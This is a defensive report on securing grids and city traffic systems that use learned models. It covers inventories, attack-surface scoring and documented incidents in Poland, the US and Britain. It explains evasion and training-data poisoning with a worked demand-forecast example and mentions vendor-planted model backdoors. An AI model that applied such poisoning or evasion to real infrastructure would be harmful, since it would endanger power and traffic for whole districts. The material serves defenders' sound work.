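# Securing smart grids and smart cities that depend on machine learning

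## How power grids and cities use learned models

A smart grid is an electricity network in which digital meters, sensors and communication links let the operator measure and control the flow of power in detail. A smart city uses similar equipment in its streets and public services. Both increasingly use learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. One model may forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, while another detects cyclists in camera images.

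Most of the equipment these models work with is older than the models. Engineers call it operational technology (OT), meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and traffic signals. A power company usually runs its OT through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system that gathers field readings and sends commands from a control room. A wrong command to OT can cut off power to a district or hold the traffic signals at a junction on red.

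The worked examples use an invented city with 100,000 smart meters, a peak demand of 250 megawatts (MW) and 200 junctions with traffic signals. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. Each meter reports every 15 minutes, so together they produce 9.6 million readings a day. Peak demand averages 2.5 kilowatts per meter, roughly what a kettle draws.

### From a meter reading to a power station

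Suppose a household meter in the example city records 0.6 kilowatt-hours between 17:00 and 17:15 on a winter evening. The meter sends that reading over a local network to a data concentrator, which forwards it with the neighbours' readings to the utility's head-end system, the server that collects and stores meter data. The reading is one of 100,000 in the city's total for that quarter of an hour, so it has almost no effect by itself. A model forecasts demand from the history of these totals, together with temperature, time of day and the calendar.

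Operators differ in how directly they use meter data in forecasts. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) forecasts demand at each grid supply point, where the national transmission network hands power to a local one. NESO's *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* slides (2026) describe two independent methods. One uses operational telemetry at the transformers, and the other uses settlement metering data, the record of past consumption that companies use to settle their accounts. Corrupt settlement data would spoil only one of the two forecasts, so staff could compare it with the other.

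The operator then buys power based on the forecast. If the model predicts that the example city will need 240 MW at 18:00, the operator arranges that much generation and holds some reserve, which is spare capacity that can raise its output quickly. If the forecast is 10 MW too low, the reserve covers the gap at little cost. If it is 40 MW too low, the operator may have to buy expensive emergency power or, at worst, disconnect customers.

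Grid operators have also begun to use learned models to set the size of the reserve. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* explains that the British operator previously derived reserve levels from statistics of past errors. A probabilistic model instead estimates how uncertain each coming period is, so the control room can hold less reserve on a predictable day and more on an uncertain one. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a consultation draft, estimates that this could save an average of 400 MW of reserve and £2.5 million a month, with fewer periods of shortage. Reserve protects the grid when a forecast is wrong, but if the same corrupt weather feed enters both the forecast and the reserve calculation, it could reduce the reserve just when the forecast fails.

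### From a roadside camera to a green light

At one of the example city's junctions, a camera on a lamppost films the northern approach. A learned model inside the camera unit classifies the road users in the picture (car, bus, cyclist, pedestrian) and works out their positions. The unit sends a short message, such as "one cyclist waiting, north arm", to the signal controller in a roadside cabinet. The video itself usually stays in the unit. Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, has tested sensors of this type on Millbank. TfL says that they identified road users with up to 98 per cent accuracy and that the system discarded all video within seconds.

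The controller runs the junction in stages, each giving a green light to movements that do not conflict. When it receives the message, it can extend the current stage by a few seconds, or end it early and give the cyclist a green light. If the camera model misses the cyclist, nothing prompts the controller to do either.

Many cities adjust their signals to traffic without using a learned model. TfL's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management* describes SCOOT, the adaptive system that has run much of London's signalling for over 30 years, as sensors that detect traffic and software that adjusts timings to manage queues. An assessor should therefore check whether the software that sets the timings uses a learned model, because a product can be called "smart" without one.

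### The layers of an industrial network

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the devices that measure and control the physical process up to office computers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, matches uses of AI to these levels. The table below condenses that scheme and adds a third column showing where the example city's equipment would fit.

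| Level | What sits there | In the example city | Typical learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Current sensors, breakers, road detectors, signal lamps | Mostly none; the devices supply data for training |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Substation controllers, signal controllers | Small ready-trained models for anomaly detection or load balancing |
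| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operators' screens | Displays and alarms for one group of substations | Models that look for early signs of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of past readings, support for the whole operation | Control-room forecasts, maintenance planning | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Billing, customer service, long-term planning | Analysis of combined OT and office data; language models |

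Models that predict a number or a class typically belong to levels 0 to 3, and language models to the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels. Real installations don't fit the table as neatly. A camera with a built-in classifier is both a field device and a small computer. Cloud systems also span the levels, because data from the street or the substation leave the OT network and results sometimes come back. NESO's forecasting platform runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and TfL has moved London's roughly 6,400 signal sites to a cloud-based system that takes in, according to UKAuthority's *Transport for London deploys new traffic signal system*, more than 16,000 traffic detectors. CISA prefers designs that push data outwards, so that the AI system needs no standing connection into the OT network.

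### What is in service, on trial and on paper

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky wrote in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that critical infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations. That fairly describes the trend, but how much depends on any given model varies widely. For security, the most useful distinction is between models that advise and models that act. A person receives the output of an advisory model and can check it against other information before any equipment moves. If the model acts, its output goes straight to equipment, so any check has to come from other software or from hardware.

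Most of the models that grid operators describe as being in service make forecasts. The Texas operator ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of the state's load, had two such tools running by August 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts demand from large flexible consumers. Both update every hour, forecasting the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. Each averages the results of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff consult the results on an internal web platform, so the tools are advisory.

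In Britain the best documented case is Quartz Solar, which combines satellite images with weather data to forecast solar output. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* reported in November 2025 that the control room of the National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses it when deciding how much reserve to buy. Sources differ on how much it improves forecasts. The magazine relayed a claim that it halved forecast errors, while *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*, an announcement by its non-profit developer, Open Climate Fix, says it halved large errors. NESO's project page, *PV Nowcasting*, reports an improvement of over 40 per cent on the operator's in-house platform for the first eight hours. All three sources report an improvement, but all rely on the people who built or commissioned the tool.

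It is also somewhat unclear how much grid operations rely on forecasts of this kind. NESO's draft strategy, published that same month, lists the solar forecasts as operationally available on its platform, but also states that third-party forecasts are only for reference and do not feed into any control-room system. These statements can both be true if people read the forecast on a screen and no other program takes it as input. Anyone assessing such a system has to find out whether people read the forecast or programs calculate with it, because the damage from a stale forecast differs between the two.

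*Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) describes how the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs a large grid in the middle of North America, uses learned forecasts of uncertainty to set reserve requirements in its markets. The paper reports production experience with one reserve product and ongoing work to extend the method to others. The models supply a number to the market calculation that assigns energy and reserve together, but they don't open breakers, so their role falls between advising operators and controlling equipment directly.

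In Boston, Google's Project Green Light models traffic from driving trends in Google Maps and recommends changes to signal timings, which the city's engineers implement. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that the programme has covered 114 intersections so far, and that an evaluation with the analytics firm INRIX found an average fall in delay of 13.5 per cent during the second phase. The programme is live in 18 cities. Vancouver began a pilot on 17 July 2026 that will run until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

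In a pilot in Cambridge, England, a learned controller set the traffic signals itself, using data from cameras made by VivaCity. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public programme for digital infrastructure, reports that the controller managed vehicle congestion as effectively as MOVA, the existing control system, and benefited pedestrians and cyclists. Earlier trials covered 15 junctions in Greater Manchester, but the 23 per cent cut in journey times often attributed to them comes from a single junction in Salford. London may follow on a much larger scale. Its new signal system can host FUSION, an adaptive optimiser that Transport for London says can replace SCOOT.

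Other grid projects are still in development. Woodhouse (2026) describes Volta, a NESO programme to build a dispatch optimiser, which will use machine learning among other techniques to work out which generators and batteries should run. ERCOT is developing a tool to find the causes of abnormal market prices.

Some of the most ambitious uses exist mainly in research papers. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews proposals for learned controllers that would regulate voltage, manage batteries or respond to grid emergencies within moments. It also reviews proposals for neural networks that would take over state estimation, the calculation that turns noisy grid readings into one best estimate of voltages and power flows. Many of the proposed controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by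 trial and error, guided by rewards. Trial and error at a real road junction is expensive and dangerous, so Garg, Chli and Vogiatzis trained their traffic-signal controller in simulation and varied the simulated conditions to help it work on real streets.

Public sources describe many learned models that advise people and few that have direct control. They may undercount the models with direct control. CISA notes that some modern controllers already run small models and that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, so an operator can own a learned model without having intended to buy one. Human oversight does not guarantee that errors are caught, since staff who rely on a model for long enough may lose the skill to notice when it is wrong.

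### Training, use and retraining

A learned model has a life in stages, and an attacker can interfere at each. In training, developers collect past examples and let an algorithm adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs come close to the known answers. Take a very simple forecaster for the example city's evening demand:

forecast in MW = a + b × (15 − temperature in °C)

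Training means choosing a and b to minimize the average squared gap between forecast and actual demand over several winters of records. If the result is a = 130 and b = 8, the forecast for an evening at 0 °C is 130 + 8 × 15 = 250 MW, the city's peak. Real models have thousands or millions of parameters but are trained on the same principle.

A model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, and only its inputs change. As households buy heat pumps and electric cars, a model trained on data from past winters slowly loses accuracy, which engineers call drift. Developers respond by retraining the model on newer data. ERCOT describes model tuning as continuous work because the grid keeps changing.

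Retraining exposes a model to bad data again, including data that nobody falsified. NESO acknowledges that it does not correct the records used to train its local forecasts for the effects of its own control room's actions on the distribution network. It also receives no data from small solar panels and batteries behind customers' meters. Defenders need to know what ordinary errors look like in such records before they can identify tampering.

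### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists sort harm to information under three properties. Each has a plain example in the city.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. It fails if a stranger copies a household's 96 daily meter readings and can tell from them when the family is away.

Integrity means that data and software are correct and free of unauthorised change. It fails if somebody alters the temperature data used to forecast demand, but it can also fail by accident. ERCOT traced most of its pricing anomalies to incorrect input data, and some such problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

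Availability means that the service works when people need it. A camera feed at a busy junction lacks availability if it stops during the rush hour. The solar forecasting project reports availability above 99.5 per cent, which still permits almost 44 hours of outage a year.

CISA reserves the word "safety" for physical harm to people or property. Whether a breach of integrity becomes a safety problem depends on what the equipment does with the false value.

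Learned models allow two more kinds of attack on integrity. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a trained model's inputs to make its output wrong. On the freezing evening above, a false temperature of 5 °C would lower the forecast to 130 + 8 × 10 = 210 MW, 40 MW less than the city will need. The attack doesn't change the model, so its forecast is correct again once it receives the true temperature.

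A poisoning attack alters the training data or training updates so that the resulting model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues express it as one optimisation inside another, in which the attacker picks the false records that maximise the trained model's errors, knowing that the developer will fit the model as closely as possible to those records. In the example city, an attacker might lower the recorded demand of past cold evenings until training yields b = 5 instead of 8. At 13 °C the poisoned forecast is only 6 MW too low, which staff may well attribute to chance. At 0 °C it is 45 MW too low, although every input that evening is genuine, and the fault will recur on each cold evening until somebody repairs the records and retrains the model.

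## Mapping every point where data or models can be reached

An attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider or insider could read, alter or block a system's data, software or commands. A security team can't test or protect a point it doesn't know about, so the work starts with an inventory. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to list their AI components and any other components that rely on them. For instance, a dispatch program may contain no learned model but will still produce bad results if it reads a bad forecast.

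### How to make the inventory

The assessor writes one entry for each model and answers six questions in order. For the example city's demand forecaster, the entry might look like this:

1. Which model is it? The entry gives its name, version, supplier and date of last retraining.
2. Which decision does it influence? The grid operator uses it to decide how much generation to buy for each period of the next day.
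3. Where do its data come from? The live inputs are meter totals, the calendar and a weather company's temperature feed. The training data are several winters of archived readings.
4. Where do people train it, and which computers run it? The vendor trains it on a rented cloud server and sends a copy to the utility's data centre.
5. Who can change it? The vendor's engineers and two utility administrators can replace the model. Anyone who can edit the archive can also change it indirectly, at the next retraining.
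6. What happens if it is wrong, or silent? A forecast that is 40 MW too low may go unnoticed until the evening. If forecasts stop arriving, staff can work from last week's demand, provided the screen shows that the figure on it is old.

Interviews alone rarely produce complete answers. Purchasing records help with the first question, since some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. For the third and fourth, CISA recommends collecting flow logs, which show which computers exchange data and can reveal a connection that nobody mentioned.

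Each inventory entry should cover set-up and maintenance as well as normal running. New York planned in 2021 to count pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles with camera sensors at twelve locations. According to the *IoT Progress Report* (2021) by the NYC Mayor's Office of the Chief Technology Officer, the sensors would send out images or video only during a brief calibration period. An inventory that covered only normal running would omit that period.

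New York also publishes a register of the algorithms its agencies use, which is a helpful template for the first three questions. Each entry in *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), by the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, gives a tool's purpose and vendor and its training, input and output data. It also grades the tool's autonomy as "informative" (it only offers a result), "supervised" (it acts after an employee approves), "monitored" (it acts unless an employee overrides it) or "fully autonomous" (it acts without anyone's involvement).

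However, a tool's autonomy grade is a poor guide to how serious its failure would be. The register grades FloodVision, which checks road-camera pictures for flooding, as fully autonomous, although staff use its output alongside other information to identify flood-prone places. Midtown in Motion, which adjusts traffic signals across the middle of Manhattan, is graded lower, as "monitored", but an error there changes the lights on busy avenues before anyone intervenes. The register has no field for who can change a tool or what happens when it fails, so a security team has to add both.

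### What learning adds to rule-based control

Before the example city had a learned forecaster, it might have used a rule to plan for 240 MW on weekday evenings below 5 °C. The rule needs a calendar and one temperature reading. An engineer can read it in a few seconds and would notice if somebody had changed 240 to 200.

The learned forecaster is more accurate, but it depends on far more equipment. Its inputs come from 100,000 meters in homes and from an outside weather company. Training also requires a central archive of past readings, which grows by 9.6 million readings a day, or about 3.5 billion a year. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operating data to plan physical damage more precisely. Training a model on readings such as voltage and temperature may also keep them accessible for longer, because the model can retain patterns from them.

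Retraining gives attackers a way in that the rule doesn't, because anyone who can alter the archive can poison the next version of the forecaster. The model file is another target. In the simple forecaster from the previous section, the file would hold two numbers, 130 and 8, and a reader could spot an 8 that had been changed to a 5. Nobody could find such a change by reading through millions of parameters. The utility can compare the file's digital fingerprint with one taken at release, which reveals whether the file was changed later but not whether the training data introduced a fault.

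Vendors and cloud services add more connections, and a supplier could deliver a model with a hidden backdoor. CISA advises buyers to ask where the vendor hosts its models and whether the product can run on the operator's premises without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. The agencies also consider it an open question whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

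Many weaknesses predate the use of machine learning. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky trace utilities' struggle with cyber threats to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. In July 2026, attackers disrupted operations in the water sector by changing passwords to disconnect networked controllers, according to *Internet of Things* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Such an attack works whether or not the site has a learned model. *The Future of Smart Cities* (2015) by DHS, the US Department of Homeland Security, warned that automation in general could add access points, erode manual skills and accidentally remove manual overrides.

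The guidance from CISA and its partners lists ten risks of using AI in OT. The table below condenses the list and adds a comparison with rule-based control.

| Risk | With a learned model | With rule-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attackers can manipulate data, models or the software that runs them | Attackers can manipulate data and software |
| Data quality | Poor training data make a poor model; central stores attract attackers | Bad readings cause errors too, but there is less need for a central store |
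| Drift | Accuracy falls as conditions move away from the training data | Settings also go out of date, but engineers can read them |
| Lack of explainability | Staff struggle to diagnose and correct errors | Engineers can trace a rule, though large sets of rules become hard to follow |
| Burden on operators | False alarms distract staff and can cause needless shutdowns | Badly set alarm limits do the same |
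| Regulation | An audit trail of decisions can be hard to produce | A log can show which rule applied |
| Dependency | Staff lose manual skills and miss what the model misses | Any long-used automation has this effect |
| Interoperability | Older equipment may use incompatible protocols or data formats | Any new system can have this problem |
| Complexity | More parts can fail, and faults are harder to find | Usually fewer parts |
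| Reliability | The model may be too unreliable to decide alone; language models can invent data | A rule can be wrong, but it doesn't invent readings |

Most of these risks exist in some form in systems without machine learning. Systems that use it differ most clearly in their training data, the model file and the difficulty of explaining an output. Drift and dependency can occur without an attacker, but they make an attack harder to notice because staff grow used to errors or stop checking.

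### Following the readings through the example city

A reading passes through collection, storage, forecasting and dispatch, and a security team can look for entry points at each stage. Suppose the example city has 250 street concentrators, each serving 400 meters, and the utility can disconnect a customer remotely through the meter, as many utilities can.

The table scores each entry point from 1 to 3 for harm and for ease of access, and ranks them by harm, then by ease. A harm score of 3 means that a single action can cut off customers' power. A score of 2 means that the city may run short of power, but reserve power or staff can still prevent a power cut. A score of 1 means that the error affects bills or a few streets. For ease of access, 3 means that the equipment is in a street or home, 2 means that a stolen or misused account at the utility or a supplier would be enough, and 1 means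 that the attacker must first get into the control-room network.

| Rank | Entry point | Possible change | Consequence | Owner | Harm | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collection: disconnect function in the head-end system | Remote disconnection of many meters | Customers lose power at once | Utility's metering department | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Dispatch: SCADA link to substations | False command to breakers | A district loses power | Grid control room | 3 | 1 |
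| 3= | Storage: archive of past readings | Altered records of cold evenings, or a stolen copy | Forecast 45 MW too low at 0 °C after retraining; exposure of household habits | Utility's data department | 2 | 2 |
| 3= | Forecasting: model file and vendor's updates | Substituted or altered model | Wrong forecasts until staff restore a good version | Forecasting vendor | 2 | 2 |
| 3= | Forecasting: weather feed | Temperature reported 5 °C too high | Forecast 40 MW too low that evening | Weather company | 2 | 2 |
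| 6 | Dispatch: transfer of the forecast to the control room | Altered or outdated figure | Operator buys the wrong amount of power | Grid control room | 2 | 1 |
| 7= | Collection: one street concentrator | False or missing readings from 400 homes | Error of about 1 MW, or 0.4 per cent of peak demand | Utility's field department | 1 | 3 |
| 7= | Collection: one household meter | False readings | One wrong bill | Utility's metering department | 1 | 3 |

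The scores are judgements for an invented city, and a real city would need its own. They mainly help a team decide what to test first. The archive, the model file and the weather feed tie for third place, but the archive deserves attention first because undoing the damage means repairing the records as well as replacing the model.

Each low score at the bottom of the ranking applies to a single device. If all 250 concentrators run the same software, one flaw could expose the readings behind all 250 MW, and the concentrator row would move up the ranking. DHS noted in 2015 that standard equipment can create this uniformity.

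The owner column shows who has to make a repair. The utility controls neither the weather company's computers nor the vendor's, so for those rows it needs contract terms, a second source to compare with, or a way to work without the supplier.

### Does learning widen the attack surface?

CISA states that adding AI makes OT systems more complex and can create new attack surfaces, especially where it introduces paths that attackers can reach from the internet. A fair test of this claim is to compare the model with the example city's old rule for the same task. If the city went back to that rule, only the model file and the vendor's updates would disappear. The disconnect function, the SCADA link, the weather feed, the transfer to the control room and the street equipment would all remain. So would the archive, which the utility needs for billing, but altering it would no longer change the forecast.

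By that count, machine learning adds one entry point and makes another more dangerous, while the two most harmful entry points existed before it. Remote sensors don't depend on learning either. Midtown in Motion has run since 2011 on travel times from radio-frequency sensors. It rates congestion as light, moderate, moderate-heavy or heavy and picks a signal plan based on the rating. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation lists its training data as "N/A", which suggests that nobody fitted it to past records.

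But this comparison somewhat understates the exposure that machine learning adds, because it assumes that the data would be in one place anyway. A utility that uses simple rules can leave many readings in the substation. To train a model that predicts equipment faults, it has to bring years of those readings together and often give a vendor access to them. Such projects commonly add an internet connection, even though the algorithm doesn't require one.

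The claim holds where a model comes with new sensors, a new central data store, regular retraining or an outside connection. It is much weaker for a small pre-trained model that runs on an existing controller, reads the sensors already attached to it and is never retrained. The CISA and DHS warnings both rest on expert judgement rather than a count of incidents.

There is also a good case that models can make a system harder to deceive. CISA lists anomaly detection as a use of models at several levels, from local controllers to business networks. In the example city, a substation measures the power flowing into a cable that serves 1,000 homes. The meters in those homes normally total about 5 per cent less, because some energy is lost on the way. If the substation measures 2.6 MW and the meters total 2.0 MW, somebody should investigate. A fixed rule could catch a gap that large, but a learned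 model is more useful when the normal gap changes with the weather, the load and the output of rooftop solar panels.

The check depends on its two sources being independent, because an intruder who controls a server through which both measurements pass can make them agree. A fault in a detector that can only raise an alarm wastes time, but a detector that can reject readings or switch equipment belongs in the table too.

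False alarms are another limit. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real faults occur. If a detector wrongly flagged one genuine reading in 10,000, it would produce 960 false alarms a day from 9.6 million readings. If an attacker altered ten readings and the detector caught them all, only about one alarm in 97 would be real. Checking the totals for 100 cables instead would require 9,600 checks a day and produce about one false alarm at the same error rate, but it would miss small changes to single meters.

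New York City has street sensors that measure floodwater depth, and FloodVision estimates depth from road cameras, so staff could compare two sources that fail in different ways. But FloodVision also runs on Google's cloud, which adds another route by which someone could reach the camera images. The benefit probably justifies that risk for a tool that informs staff about flooding, but the case would be weaker if the same route let anyone send commands back to street equipment.

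### How New York counted its devices

When New York set out to secure its connected devices, it had a budget of $150,000 and didn't know how many devices it owned. Maria Sumnicht, who led the work at NYC Cyber Command, the city's cybersecurity agency, writes in *The Need to Secure IoT in America’s Largest Cities* that city agencies were connecting unvetted devices to municipal networks, and nobody knew which existing devices still had contractual support. Many agencies didn't know what counted as a connected device.

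New York City began its inventory in October 2021, when the Mayor's Office of the Chief Technology Officer and Cyber Command sent agencies a questionnaire about their projects that used connected devices. They distributed it through a new mailing list, which eighteen agencies had joined by November. In December the Office said the inventory was still in progress and a standard review process for devices was planned.

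Cyber Command also used the purchasing process to identify new equipment. When an agency wanted to buy technology, the city's budget office asked whether Cyber Command had reviewed it, as Sumnicht explained in SecurityInfoWatch's *GSO 2025 Q&A* (2023). Vendors had to sign three agreements, covering cloud hosting, support and upgrades, and penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with permission. The penetration testing agreement required the vendor to fix every flaw the testers rated critical, high or medium.

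Sumnicht considers the programme a success that other cities could copy, but Sumnicht also built it, and neither account gives a final number of devices. A check at the point of purchase also misses anything already installed and anything free. The city's register of algorithms lists several free tools. For example, two mayoral offices use the free version of the design program Canva without a contract with the company.

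That register also has gaps. For 2025, 19 of the 58 participating agencies reported 86 tools, up from 55 a year earlier. It covers only tools that use machine learning or a similar method, help make policy decisions, and materially affect the public. A model that predicts when a pump needs servicing might well be excluded, although its failure could interrupt a service. Several entries identify the training data only as belonging to the vendor, so they don't show how someone could tamper with the data.

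New York State's comptroller, its chief auditor, reported in August 2026 that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest register lists a record number of tools. According to Smart Cities Dive, the audit also found no agreement on what counts as AI, so two agencies with the same product could differ on whether to report it. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public.

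Organizations may lack an inventory even when the law requires one. US federal agencies had until September 2024 to list their networked devices. Two years after the deadline, GAO found that 15 of the 22 agencies it reviewed had an inventory and 11 were keeping theirs up to date. Ten had recorded all the required information, such as software versions, and seven met every requirement. Agencies blamed technical limits, too few resources and competing priorities.

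Sumnicht recommends repeating the count periodically and, ideally, automating it. An automatic scan can find a forgotten camera that responds on the network. It is less likely to find a model inside that camera or on a vendor's server, and it can't show which decisions depend on the camera's images. In New York, the road cameras belong to the transport department, but FloodVision belongs to the environmental department. A list of devices sorted by owner would not show that a fault in the transport department's cameras can cause errors in the environmental department's flood reports.

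The finished inventory also needs protection. CISA counts asset inventories and network diagrams among the data attackers value most, because they stay useful for years. New York's environmental department withheld the name of its AI cybersecurity vendor from the public register for a similar reason. A city can publish the purpose of its models and keep the list of accounts, connections and weak points in a restricted version, which also belongs in the inventory.

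## Identifying likely attackers and their ways in

The inventory lists where somebody could interfere with the example city's systems. To decide what to test first, the security team also needs a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want, what access they need and how patient they are. These answers depend on one another. A thief who wants customer records needs access only to the billing database, while somebody who wants to black out a district has to reach the equipment that controls its power. An attacker who poisons the archive has to be willing to wait for the next retraining.

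Real incidents are the best basis for a threat model, though some are much better documented than others. An investigator who has examined the damaged equipment can often work out how the attacker got in, whereas a newspaper report may confirm little more than that an incident occurred. Laboratory tests show which attacks are possible but don't identify who is attempting them.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

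On 29 December 2025, in freezing and snowy weather, an attacker sabotaged at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. These sites are distributed energy resources, a term for the small generators, batteries and flexible loads spread across a grid. The same attacker tried to destroy data at a manufacturing company and at a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, compares the attacks to arson because the attacker destroyed things and asked for no ransom.

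Each farm had a device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway, and it accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen login may have opened many of them. Once inside, the attacker used default passwords to log in to controllers and damage their software. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that even losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time.

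A smaller grid might not cope as well. If the example city drew 60 MW of its 250 MW peak from 30 sites of 2 MW each, losing them all would leave a larger gap than the 40 MW forecast error described earlier. Losing contact with the farms could also do harm by itself, because a learned model that uses their live output would have to work with old or missing values, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

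At the large heat plant, suspicious activity began in March 2025, nine months before the sabotage. The intruder worked mostly during office hours, looked for computers with "scada" in their names and copied the database of user accounts in July. Investigators could not confirm that the same people returned late in the year, though the pattern suggests it. The final attack failed because security software detected a destructive program starting to change decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 computers. A second attempt the same day also failed.

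CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, added a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, to the account of the attack. The attacker started at a wind farm's firewall and moved to a cellular router on the same site. The router was on a private cellular network that the grid company used to communicate with remote equipment. The network's configuration let any connected device contact any other, so the attacker could reach a controller at the heat plant and, through it, the plant's OT network.

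After a week of studying that network, the attacker stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators restored them quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so staff first blamed them and reported the stoppage only for information. Staff began repairs while the attacker was still in the network, and resetting the controllers erased their logs. The investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to enter an OT network through a private cellular network. It advises operators who cannot check the security of such a network to trust it no more than the internet. If any street concentrators or signal cabinets in the example city share a cellular network, the inventory needs a line for that network.

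The attacker's identity is less certain than the method. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers behind the attack largely matched those used by a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. It could not determine whether Sandworm, a group with a record of destructive attacks on Ukraine's energy sector, also took part. Western governments link both groups to Russian intelligence services. Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports that the industrial security company Dragos attributes the attack to a group it calls ELECTRUM. A utility does not need to settle who was responsible, because its defences depend much more on the attacker's methods and patience than on the name.

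### Exposed controllers in the United States

The campaigns against US targets needed less preparation. The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that owners had left reachable from the internet. These small industrial computers run equipment such as pumps and valves. Seven US agencies first warned of the attacks in April 2026 and updated their advisory, AA26-097A, in July. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists victims in local government, water and energy. The attackers used rented servers and the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to the controllers. They copied the control programs, changed or deleted parts of them and falsified the values on operators' screens.

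Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone noticing. At one site, the attackers kept the program's normal functions but added instructions that overrode its safe operating parameters. Such limits would also be the last protection against a dangerous output from a learned model, so they need as much protection as the model. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss. The agencies think the escalation is probably a response to the hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel.

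By early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, according to The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that in some towns the attacks affected water pressure and officials told residents to boil water as a precaution.

A second advisory, AA26-231A, followed on 19 August. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who search for exposed controllers and then read and write their memory with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies do not identify the attackers, but judge that they are probably exploring sites and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption.

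Others have reported similar preparation. Dragos found that a group it calls KAMACITE mapped control loops (a sensor, a controller and the equipment the controller adjusts) across US infrastructure throughout 2025. State-aligned groups also collected configuration and alarm files, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*. Intruders can use these files to learn which changes would disturb a process and which alarms would reveal them. The same access can serve ordinary espionage, as in the reported hacking of Tehran's street cameras, so defenders often can't tell from a theft whether sabotage will follow.

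### The British power plant

The public evidence is thinner for an attack in Britain. The Telegraph reported on 22 August 2026 that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small power plant for four days in July. The energy department confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). But the government has not formally blamed anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. The link to Iran and the length of the shutdown therefore rest on press reports, mainly in The Telegraph and the Financial Times.

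Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reportedly received no notice of an outage from regulated power-station operators. That is consistent with the department's statement if the plant was too small to fall under the reporting rules. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents. He also said the type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) raises the possibility of repeat attacks on other small generators, but their owners don't know which weakness to fix because the attackers' way in has not been published.

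### Has anyone tampered with a learned model?

None of the published accounts of these incidents mentions tampering with a learned model. The attackers erased files, changed passwords, rewrote control programs and falsified displays. These methods would have worked equally well at a site without machine learning.

The attackers in Poland and the United States found easier ways to cause disruption than manipulating machine learning models. Most of the models that grid operators describe publicly only advise people, and somebody who can already stop a turbine has little reason to spend weeks biasing a forecast.

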